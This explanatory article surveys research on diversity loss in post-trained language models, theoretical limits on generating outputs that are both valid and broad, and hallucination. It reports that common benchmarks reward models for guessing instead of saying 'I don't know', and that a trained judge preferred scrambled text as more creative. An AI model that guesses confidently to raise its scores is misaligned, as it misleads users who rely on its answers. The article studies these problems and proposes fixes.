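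The formula also shows why raising the sampling temperature is a poor remedy. If a user could apply a temperature of 6 to whole answers, it would restore the 60/40 split but weaken the quality factor from exp(u/b) to exp(u/(a + b)). A bad joke that is as familiar as a good one but worse by 0.5 would go from 148 times less likely than the good one to 2.3 times less likely. Another problem is that ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, not whole answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead propose changing the prompt so that the model lists several answers with probabilities.

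### How strong the bias is

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to consider the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated strength of the bias was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using another, with a margin of error of 0.07 for each.

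Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and the estimate would count that as bias. The numbers also can't be used directly in the formula, because the test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With b = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, not 6. The data are therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for a collapse as severe as the one in the example.

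Developers also use models as judges, which could make the problem worse if training made those judges favor the same kinds of answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models at each stage of training. Stories from the trained models were clearly more predictable, with surprisal per token 7% to 9% lower in one family and 24% to 25% lower in the other, as measured with a base model from the opposite family.

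The same models hardly changed as judges. When the trained models were asked which of two stories was better, none showed an estimated increase of even one percentage point in its preference for the more predictable story. The test used only ten prompts, so an increase of up to about five points is still possible on the pairs that differed most. These results measure only the change during training, so the models could have favored predictable text from the start. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did.

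When asked for the "more creative" story, one trained judge preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time. Using such a judge to reward creativity might produce incoherent text instead of original stories.

### The stage where variety disappears

Preference training can't be the only cause, because much of the variety can disappear earlier. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows OLMo 3 7B through two lines of training, Think and Instruct. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over 15 tasks.

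| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The effect of DPO on variety depended heavily on the training that came before it. Think was fine-tuned on examples from only two teacher models and had little variety left for DPO to remove. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources and lost much more variety during DPO. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some of the variety that Think had lost.

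The answers lost diversity mainly in meaning. On story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance between its answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Because Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording, it could fail to detect this kind of narrowing entirely.

Other studies disagree about which stage matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning alone reduced diversity, and that the loss grew with the number of training examples. The more closely a model fits a narrow set of examples, the less varied its answers become.

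This may explain why larger chat models often repeat themselves more. Springer and colleagues had models write stories and measured the entropy of eight features, such as genre and location. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but among the released chat versions, larger models wrote less varied ones. At least some of the chat versions had also undergone preference training, so the comparison across sizes doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

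### What the lost variety buys

Some of the variety that training removes is wrong answers. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, the OLMo 3 base model gets 56% right on a single attempt, and the final Think model gets 93%. To separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures variety again among correct answers only. If the loss is just as large there, the model has dropped good answers along with bad ones.

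When only correct answers were counted, 83% of the lost variety remained on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The figure was 57% to 64% on math problems, 38% on one set of programming problems, and less than 10% on another, HumanEval, where nearly all the lost variety in meaning consisted of wrong answers. Stories have no correct answer, but a judge model preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The effective number of different stories in a sample of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

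Sampling more answers from a model helps little when its answers are already reliable and nearly identical. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The base model with 16 attempts was still less accurate than the Think model with one. A model can also be more predictable without being more reliable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception itself.

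Some tasks require unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the model's probability for each move and always played the move that beats the most likely one. In a second game, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

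| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model was far from perfect but beat every trained version, and the same was true at 8 billion parameters. The trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. In a small poetry contest, people found the base models' poems the most original, while training seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original.

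Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached the opposite conclusion by counting only outputs that meet a quality standard. They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe the input but leave the program's purpose open. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input, and two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs. One of their scores is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

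Models with preference training often scored lower than base and fine-tuned models on ordinary measures of diversity, but they scored higher on measures that included quality. In programming, their valid outputs were less varied, but they produced so many more of them that they still scored higher on the combined measure. They also scored higher on a similar measure for stories, which used a judge model.

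Suppose that in 100 attempts, a base model writes 20 valid programs, 18 of them distinct, while a model trained on human preferences writes 90, 27 of them distinct. The base model's valid programs are more varied (90% are distinct, compared with 30%), but the trained model gives the user more distinct programs to choose from. With many more attempts, the trained model might run out of new programs first. Which model is better therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make and how easily they can discard invalid programs.

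The two studies are therefore compatible. West and Potts chose tasks in which almost any single answer is acceptable and only the distribution of answers can be wrong, so training can do little to improve reliability. Shypula and colleagues chose tasks in which the base model often fails. Their standard for programs is low, though, because a program that runs may still do nothing useful. Another weakness is that their pairwise score for programs counts a valid and an invalid program as different. A model that wrote the same valid program half the time and failed the other half would score about 0.5, even though it produced only one distinct valid program.

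### Whether collapse is inevitable

A model has to be narrower than something for "collapse" to mean anything. Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the people it is supposed to imitate. They use the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

The *collision ratio* is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio above 1 means that two of the model's answers are more likely to match than two people's answers. Suppose people split 50/30/20 among three survey answers and a model splits 80/15/5. The collision probabilities are 0.38 for people and about 0.67 for the model, so the ratio is 1.75.

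Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to the human distribution can't have a very different collision probability. If p is the human distribution and q is the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof compares pairs of answers. The chance of drawing two identical answers can't differ by more than the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between them. The KL divergence for independent pairs is twice that for single answers, so the bound is the square root of the single-answer divergence. In the survey example, that divergence is about 0.25, so the two chances can differ by at most about 0.5, and they actually differ by 0.285.

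Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reduce this divergence, so with enough human answers and a good fit, the collapse must disappear. But the guarantee is weak for long texts. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over 100 tokens, and the bound then allows a gap of 1, the largest gap possible between two probabilities. The bound also limits only the difference between the probabilities, so their ratio can still be large. If people repeat an answer 0.1% of the time and a model repeats itself 5% of the time, the difference is only 0.049, but the collision ratio is 50.

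The researchers then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose an answer. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After more than about 3,000 examples, all four had medians within 10% of the human level on every survey. On one survey, however, the model that started closest to the human level rose to a ratio of 2.22 after a little training before it came back down.

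On programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar the programs' structures were, since two complete programs are almost never identical. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen models varied more than human programmers and the Gemma models varied less, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 is the human level. Fine-tuning on accepted human programs moved all four models toward 1. Some of the excess variety in the Qwen models may have been errors, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

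Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning made models less varied, while Skobelev and colleagues found that it brought them closer to human variety. The results differ because the models learned from different kinds of examples. A model trained on thousands of different people's answers to the same questions can learn how much those people disagree, but training on a narrow set of polished answers reduces variety. Even a model with a collision ratio of exactly 1 can give answers in the wrong proportions, as when it splits 20/80 between two answers where people split 80/20.

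This result doesn't carry over to preference training. If judges favor familiar answers, even the best possible model under the reward based on their judgments is narrower than the base model. Collecting more of the same judgments only makes the estimate of that reward more precise. To keep the variety, developers have to change the reward, the penalty or what the later training is allowed to affect.

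Springer and colleagues added short labels to the pretraining documents, describing features such as topic and the people involved, so that the model learned to write a label before the text. They then fine-tuned the model on the answers but not on the labels, which kept its choice of subject closer to what it had learned in pretraining. In stories by a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the base model and the ordinary fine-tuned one.

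## Proofs about generators that must be both valid and broad

The narrowing of chat models comes from particular examples and rewards, which developers can change. Theorists have asked more generally whether anything that learns from examples can avoid all invalid outputs and still produce the full range of valid ones. Their proofs don't depend on how the generator is built, so they also cover future systems. One group of proofs treats generation as an endless game without probabilities. Another estimates how often a model must make false statements if it fits its training data well.

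### A game without feedback

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defined the game, which is played by an adversary and a generator. A *language* here is any infinite set of strings, such as all working programs. Both players have the same numbered list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and lists its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't listed yet. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K. It gets no feedback on its outputs and doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

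In an older version of the game, the learner has to name K. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that this is impossible even for some simple lists of candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win for every list, so generating is much easier than naming.

An example with integers shows what winning can cost. Let each candidate consist of all multiples of some power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) plus finitely many extra numbers. Suppose the adversary has listed 1, 2 and 3. K could then be

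- all positive integers,
- the even numbers plus 1 and 3,
- the multiples of 4 plus 1, 2 and 3,
- the multiples of 8 plus 1, 2 and 3,

and so on without end. Each of these sets lies inside the one before it. No new number is certain to be in K. For example, 4 belongs to the first three sets but not to the fourth.

A cautious generator can still win by outputting a new multiple of 2 at the first step, of 4 at the second, of 8 at the third, and so on. If K is the multiples of 8 plus some extras, every output from the third step on is correct. But the generator has no way to determine that it could have stopped at 8, so it must keep moving to higher powers of 2. By the tenth step it is choosing from only one in every 1,024 positive integers, and at most nine of its outputs will ever be below 1,000. If K is all the positive integers, every output is correct, but the generator misses nearly all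 of the language.

At step t, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm takes the first t candidate languages and keeps those that contain every string listed so far. Among these, it finds the candidates that are subsets of every earlier one it kept, and it outputs a string from the last of them. The target language K eventually joins this nested sequence permanently. Every candidate after K in the sequence is a subset of K, so its strings are valid. But the outputs may come from thinner and thinner subsets, which they compare to mode collapse. They left open whether a valid generator has to lose breadth in this way.

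### Why full breadth is out of reach

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered this for the strictest meaning of breadth. They replaced the adversary with random training examples, drawn independently from a distribution that gives every string in K a positive probability and all other strings none. After n examples, the generator has a *range*, the set of strings it could output with any probability above zero. They define two properties:

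- *Consistency* means that the probability that the range contains only unseen strings of K approaches 1 as n grows.
- *Breadth* means that the probability that the range contains every unseen string of K approaches 1.

A generator with both properties would eventually have a range equal to the unseen part of K. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this is impossible whenever no learner can name K from the list of candidates. Their proof requires that a computer can decide whether a given string is in the generator's range. They show that this condition holds for any generator that writes one token at a time, including a language model that calls other programs.

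The proof works because full breadth would reveal K. Suppose the generator's range and the training examples together made up exactly K. A program could then check which of the first n possible strings are in this combined set and name the first candidate on the list that matches it on all n. As n grows, every wrong candidate ahead of K eventually fails to match, so the program settles on K. But no program can do that for these lists. Most of the technical work is showing that naming K from random examples is no easier than naming it from an adversary's examples.

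In the integer game, the adversary can force this failure by listing 1 and then only even numbers. Because K might be just the even numbers plus 1, the generator's range must at some point shrink to the unlisted even numbers. The adversary then lists 3 and returns to the even numbers until the range has dropped the other odd numbers again, then lists 5, and so on. It eventually lists every positive integer, so K is the set of all positive integers, yet the range leaves out nearly half of K infinitely often.

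The result depends on the generator seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator can be both consistent and broad for every list if it also sees invalid strings labeled as invalid. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could provide such examples to language models.

### Settling for a share of the language

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked for less than everything. They put all strings in a fixed order and measured what share of K's first N strings the generator ever outputs:

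lower density = lim inf (as N → ∞) of (outputs among K's first N strings) / N

The lim inf is the lowest value the share keeps returning to as N grows. It is zero for the cautious generator in the integer game when K is all the positive integers.

No generator can guarantee a lower density above 1/2, even if it knows K from the start, because the adversary can always list the earliest string that neither player has used. Kleinberg and Wei built a generator that eventually stops making errors and whose output has a lower density of at least 1/8 in K for every list. Later that year, their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised this guarantee to the maximum of 1/2. The paper also lets the adversary hide part of K. If the strings it reveals have a lower density of 40% in K, the generator's output can still have a lower density of at least 20%.

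A simple rule achieves 1/2 in the integer game, as long as the adversary never repeats a number. The generator answers each number with the smallest unused number that can be halved the same number of times before becoming odd. It answers 3 with 1, 12 with 4, and 40 with 8. If K consists of the multiples of 4 and the extra number 3, then 1 is a mistake, but only the finitely many extra numbers can cause such mistakes. If K is all the positive integers, odd numbers keep arriving and the generator answers each with another odd number. A generator that works for every list of candidates is much harder to build, because it has to return to broader candidates repeatedly while going outside K only finitely many times.

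This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. Kalavasis and colleagues require the generator to be able to produce every remaining string after a finite amount of training, whereas density counts everything the generator outputs over an endless game in which new examples keep correcting it.

### Gaps that an average hides

A set of outputs can have high density and still have large gaps. Suppose it contains every positive integer except ten in a row starting at 2¹⁰, eleven in a row starting at 2¹¹, and so on for each higher power of two. Less than 0.02% of the first million integers are missing, and that share approaches zero as the range grows, but the gaps get longer without limit. In a real language, such a gap could be a whole topic or style.

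Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, measure the lowest share of a language's strings that a generator produces in any sufficiently large stretch. The best share that can be guaranteed depends on the language. For every value from 0 to 1/2, they constructed a list of candidate languages that includes one for which that value is exactly the best guarantee. When the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best guarantee for every candidate language at once.

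The guarantee depends on how the candidates divide up a stretch of strings. A layer is the set of strings that belong to one candidate but not to the next smaller one. The generator can't safely use a layer until the adversary has listed a string from it, so the adversary gets the first string of each layer. The generator can therefore claim five of ten neighboring strings if they form five layers of two, but none if they form ten layers of one.

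Language models represent texts as points with many coordinates, so Kleinberg and Wei also studied strings arranged in two or more dimensions, using boxes in place of stretches. In this setting, guarantees for different languages can conflict. In one family of languages, a generator can guarantee a local density of 1/4 for one particular language, and a different generator can guarantee 1/2 for all the others. But if a single generator guarantees x for that language and y for the rest, x + y is at most 1/2, so a generator that guarantees 1/2 for the others can only guarantee 0 for that one. The proofs have been checked in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step.

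### Whether errors buy breadth

All these generators eventually stop making errors. Relaxing this requirement sometimes increases breadth. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) count a string only if the generator produces it before a deadline that depends on its place in the order. For some lists, any generator that eventually stops erring then has a density of zero, however late the deadlines are. The adversary can hold back most of K for as long as it likes, and because the generator has to stop guessing at the missing strings, their deadlines pass before it produces them.

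A generator that never stops making errors, but whose share of errors shrinks toward zero, can get back to a density of 1/2 if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with the string's place. If the string in place i is due by step i², the share of errors among the first t outputs can't shrink faster than 1/√t without the density falling to zero. For a million outputs, that means on the order of a thousand errors.

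Allowing errors doesn't always help, though. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied collections of languages too large to put in a numbered list. For one such collection, a generator can eventually stop making errors, but no generator can guarantee that it will cover more than a vanishing share of the language, no matter how many errors it is allowed.

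### From endless games to real models

These theorems are little help in estimating how often a real model errs. A language model that samples from its unchanged probabilities can produce any string. Under the definitions of Kalavasis and colleagues, it therefore has full breadth and is inconsistent, whether half of its statements are false or one in a billion. Their theorem also concerns guarantees for every language on a list, while a developer needs only one model that works on the text people use.

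The time scale is another problem, because a generator can make a billion errors and still win the game, as long as the number is finite. A generator's output can also have zero density in the limit and still include all the variety anyone could use in a lifetime. But the reason for the impossibility does apply in practice. Valid examples alone may not show how far to generalize, and more examples of the same kind don't always settle it.

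Worst-case theorems don't predict how measured error rates vary between models and programming languages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invent the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programs import. The rates ranged from 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Every model's rate was higher in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

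### Facts that appear only once

Estimating a rate requires probabilities. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered arbitrary facts, which no rule can derive from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed that the training data contained no false statements. They call a model *calibrated* if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. This definition applies to whole statements, unlike order and shape calibration, which apply to tokens.

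Suppose the training data are a million posts about lunches, and 150,000 of them state a fact that appears in no other post. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next post will state a fact missing from the data is this share, 15%. A calibrated model must therefore put about 15% of its probability on lunches that aren't in the data. A few of those lunches really happened, but the data don't show which, and far more of them didn't, so nearly all of the 15% goes to false statements.

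Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets if all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. If the lunch model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, it must hallucinate at least 0.15 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 14.3% of the time. If its miscalibration is 0.10, the bound falls to 4.3%.

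The paper's title sounds more absolute than its result. Kalai and Vempala write that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can give up calibration. Lowering the temperature is a crude way to do this, because it usually makes rare true statements less likely along with false ones. The bound also doesn't explain every kind of error. Titles of published articles usually appear many times in the training data, and a model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so neither kind of error is statistically necessary.

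In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can answer "I don't know". They turned a generator into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If half the statements are valid and half are false, the generator's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the number of valid answers. For facts without a pattern, the classifier can do little better than chance, so the generator must err often. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Because it lacked this knowledge, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

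### Tests that reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

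Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. It can expect 64 points if it guesses and 60 if it abstains, even though guessing adds 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

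p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). The model that guesses now expects −44 points, and the one that abstains still gets 60.

The arithmetic shows what a model trained only for test scores would do, but developers also train for other goals. It doesn't measure how much of any real model's hallucination comes from such tests. The proposal is still useful because it separates two models that ordinary accuracy ranks in the wrong order for anyone who relies on the answers.

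### Whether novelty and error have the same source

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give the strongest version of the claim that validity and breadth conflict. They say a model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting every training statement is true, so a model can't hallucinate without innovating. Das and Srivastava proved that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates too. If there are a thousand unseen statements for every fact, then on average at least 99.9% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

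These proofs rely mainly on the assumption that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. This is reasonable for facts such as what someone ate for lunch but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can give correct sums that appear nowhere in its data. It also doesn't suit fiction, since a new story isn't false. In these proofs, novelty and error both come from generalizing beyond the data, but how good the results are depends on how much can be learned from the data about which new outputs are valid.

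Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment with models that predict each word from the few words before it. They trained them on 2,350 short customer reviews and counted an output as a hallucination if a judge didn't recognize it as a review. The hallucination rate closely followed the share of new outputs. This is weak evidence about modern language models, because such simple models often produce gibberish, and failing to look like a review is different from being false.

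Abstention can remove false outputs with almost no loss of valid variety. Suppose the lunch model says "I don't know" whenever it would have stated a lunch that isn't in its data. This removes the 15% of outputs that were almost all false, while every true statement from the data stays as likely as before. The model loses only the few unseen lunches it would have gotten right by luck. Lowering the temperature would also have reduced the variety of true statements from the data.

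The generator in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game can't abstain, because it must output a new string at every step. Abstention also doesn't help a mathematician who wants new conjectures, since a model that declines whenever it leaves its training data will never offer one. To offer useful conjectures, a model would need some way to tell good new statements from bad ones. The invalid examples in Kalavasis and colleagues' positive result provide that information, and Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

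## Hallucination and creativity inside language models

People sometimes describe hallucination and creativity as a single ability that is welcome in a story and unwelcome in an answer. This idea can mean three different things:

- Both come from *unlikely draws*. A sampler that picks improbable tokens makes text more surprising and also more often wrong.
- Both come from *generalizing beyond the training data*, as the statistical account of hallucination implies.
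- Both depend on *the same internal components*, so a change inside the model that weakens one also weakens the other.

A better sampler would help with errors that come from unlikely draws, while information about which new outputs are valid would help with errors that come from generalization. If hallucination and creativity share components inside the model, changing those components to reduce hallucination will also make the model somewhat less creative.

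Many hallucinations are likely outputs, although *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) ties the risk to unlikely draws. It claims that whatever makes creative text possible, such as temperature, necessarily increases the risk of hallucination. Yet even greedy decoding produces false answers. In the experiments of *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, 2025), one model invents questions about things that don't exist, such as made-up concepts in physics, and another model answers them. The models answered each other's questions very consistently, which would be unlikely if every invented answer were a rare draw.

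To test the claim about shared components, researchers have to change the model itself. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* with two openly published chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Replacing a component's output with its average

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, which every layer adds to. In each layer, *attention heads* add information from earlier tokens, then a small network called an *MLP block* processes each position separately. The model computes the logits from the residual stream after the last layer.

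*Ablation* means disabling a component to find out what it contributes. Glazer and colleagues used *mean ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its average over many texts. Suppose a component usually adds about 2 to one of the numbers but adds 5 when the text mentions a king. After mean ablation, it adds about 2 every time. The rest of the model still receives roughly its usual input, but the component's output no longer depends on the text.

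The researchers disabled each attention head and each quarter of every MLP block, one at a time. They split the MLP blocks because disabling a whole block did too much damage. They then measured how far each change lowered the model's scores on two story tests. In the first, the model gets three cue words and writes at most five sentences, avoiding the obvious plot. With "petrol, diesel, pump", for example, the story must not be about filling up a car. The score, called *surprise*, is the average embedding distance between consecutive sentences. In the second test, CS4, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements, and GPT-4 judges its creativity.

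For each model, they averaged each component's ranks on the two tests and kept the ten components whose removal hurt creativity most. They then disabled these one at a time while the model answered 2,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 real search queries from Natural Questions. The model had to reply with a word or phrase, and decoding was deterministic. They counted any reply that didn't match an accepted answer as a hallucination.

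Disabling several of the ten components made the models more accurate on both sets of questions. For comparison, the researchers disabled 200 randomly chosen components, and the gains they highlight are much larger than any in that comparison. The models also remained fluent. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles rose only from 6.501 to 6.512 for Qwen and from 6.395 to 6.414 for Llama.

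### What the corrected answers look like

Some of the corrections are real. Qwen originally answered that Italy, the winner of the 2006 World Cup, had hosted it, and disabling any one of three components changed the answer to Germany. Qwen also changed its answer for Ralph Fiennes's character in *Schindler's List* from Oskar Schindler to the correct one, Amon Göth. Both wrong answers were very familiar names connected with the topic, so these errors don't look much like the result of too much creativity.

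Other corrections replaced answers that weren't false. Asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, Qwen first answered "clothing" and later "skirt". Asked for the decade in which the New Model Army was created, it first answered "1645", which is the right year, and later "1640s". The scoring counted both first answers as hallucinations, so part of the gain may come from more specific or better formatted answers. Glazer and colleagues checked that the answers hardly changed in length, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, since "1645" and "1640s" are almost equally long. A judge who accepts any true answer could separate this effect from a reduction in false statements.

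The main results include only components that beat the random control. The paper gives corrected answers for four components in Llama and five in Qwen. If no others passed, 11 of the 20 components most strongly tied to creativity did not improve accuracy clearly more than a random one did. The overlap would still be real, because chance alone would seldom put four or five components out of ten beyond the range of the control.

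The choice of control is a bigger problem. Disabling a random component probably changes very little, whereas the chosen ten all had a large effect on stories. Disabling such influential components might move any score further, up or down. Suppose the effects on accuracy follow a bell curve centered on zero for both groups, but spread three times as widely for the influential components. About 26% of the influential components, or two or three out of ten, would then exceed a level that only 2.5% of random ones reach. A stricter control would use components from the same layers that have an equally large effect on some unrelated task, such as translation.

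### Steering in both directions

*Activation steering* changes the residual stream directly instead of disabling a component. Glazer and colleagues took 50 sets of cue words and asked for a creative story and a straightforward one from each. At a chosen layer, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each story. The creativity direction is the difference between the two group averages:

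v = average over creative stories − average over straightforward stories

While the model writes, steering adds a multiple of this direction, v, to the residual stream h at every token, giving h + αv. A positive α pushes the model toward creative stories, and a negative α away from them. The researchers steered at the layer where doing so changed surprise most consistently, which was layer 16 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA and the surprise score of the stories.

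| α | Llama, accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2 | 0.039 | 50.0 | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1 | 0.047 | 49.5 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2 | 0.051 | 45.0 | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2 | 0.053 | 37.5 | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0 | 0.057 | 33.8 | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity improved accuracy by 4 to 5 points and lowered surprise by about a quarter. The accuracy gain is the study's best evidence, because careless interference with a model usually makes it less accurate.

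Steering toward creativity gives weaker evidence. At α = 2, Qwen lost more than 11 points of accuracy and its surprise score rose by only 5%. At α = 1, it lost 7.5 points and its stories were no more surprising. A push toward story writing may simply disturb a model that is answering quiz questions. The paper's main graph hides how much larger the accuracy loss was than the gain in surprise, because it rescales each measure to fill the whole range.

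Even if the effect is exactly as Glazer and colleagues describe, someone who runs the model could often avoid the tradeoff by steering it away from creativity for quiz questions and leaving it unsteered for stories. The researchers suggest designs that separate creative and factual modes. A shared direction is a serious obstacle only when the same output has to be both inventive and true, as a scientific hypothesis does.

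### What the two directions might share

Glazer and colleagues also built a hallucination direction. They asked each model 500 TriviaQA questions and subtracted the average residual stream for correct answers from the average for wrong ones. They then compared the two directions by their *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0. The directions for creativity and hallucination had a similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

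As a control, the researchers computed a direction for sentiment from positive and negative film reviews. Its similarity to creativity was −0.46 in Qwen and −0.07 in Llama, and its similarity to hallucination was −0.39 and −0.13. So sentiment is not aligned with creativity in either model the way hallucination is. But −0.46 is far from 0, even though the researchers chose sentiment because it was unrelated. Directions inside these models evidently overlap quite often, and one control is not enough to tell how unusual a similarity of 0.74 is.

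The alignment could also come from something that creative stories and wrong answers both involve, such as uncertainty. A model that has to avoid the obvious plot has many ways to continue, and a model that doesn't know an answer also spreads its probability over several options. If each direction had a similarity of 0.86 with a direction for uncertainty, and the two had nothing else in common, their similarity to each other would be 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74.

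The direction may instead control distance from the typical answer. The surprise score is higher when sentences move away from the one before. Glazer and colleagues also tried steering on two standard creativity tests that don't involve stories: the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of a common object, and the Divergent Association Task, which asks for words that are as unrelated as possible. Steering toward creativity raised Qwen's score on the word task from 68.1 to 73.7, and steering toward factual accuracy lowered it to 60.7. The direction therefore affects more than stories, but these tests also give higher scores to unusual answers. None of the automatic scores measures whether a reader would find the result good.

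Researchers could test for uncertainty by comparing correct answers that a model gives confidently with correct answers it gives hesitantly. Falsehood can't explain the difference, since all the answers are correct. If removing that difference from both directions also removed the alignment between them, what they share would be uncertainty, and calling it "creativity" would be misleading.

### Other components linked to hallucination

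Research on hallucination rather than creativity suggests another explanation. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected correct and false answers to TriviaQA questions. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the answers apart by how much each neuron, an individual unit of the MLP blocks, contributed. The training method sets most of the classifier's weights to zero, which left fewer than one neuron in a thousand. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the classifier identified false answers with 83.6% accuracy using these neurons, compared with 65.2% using the same number of random neurons.

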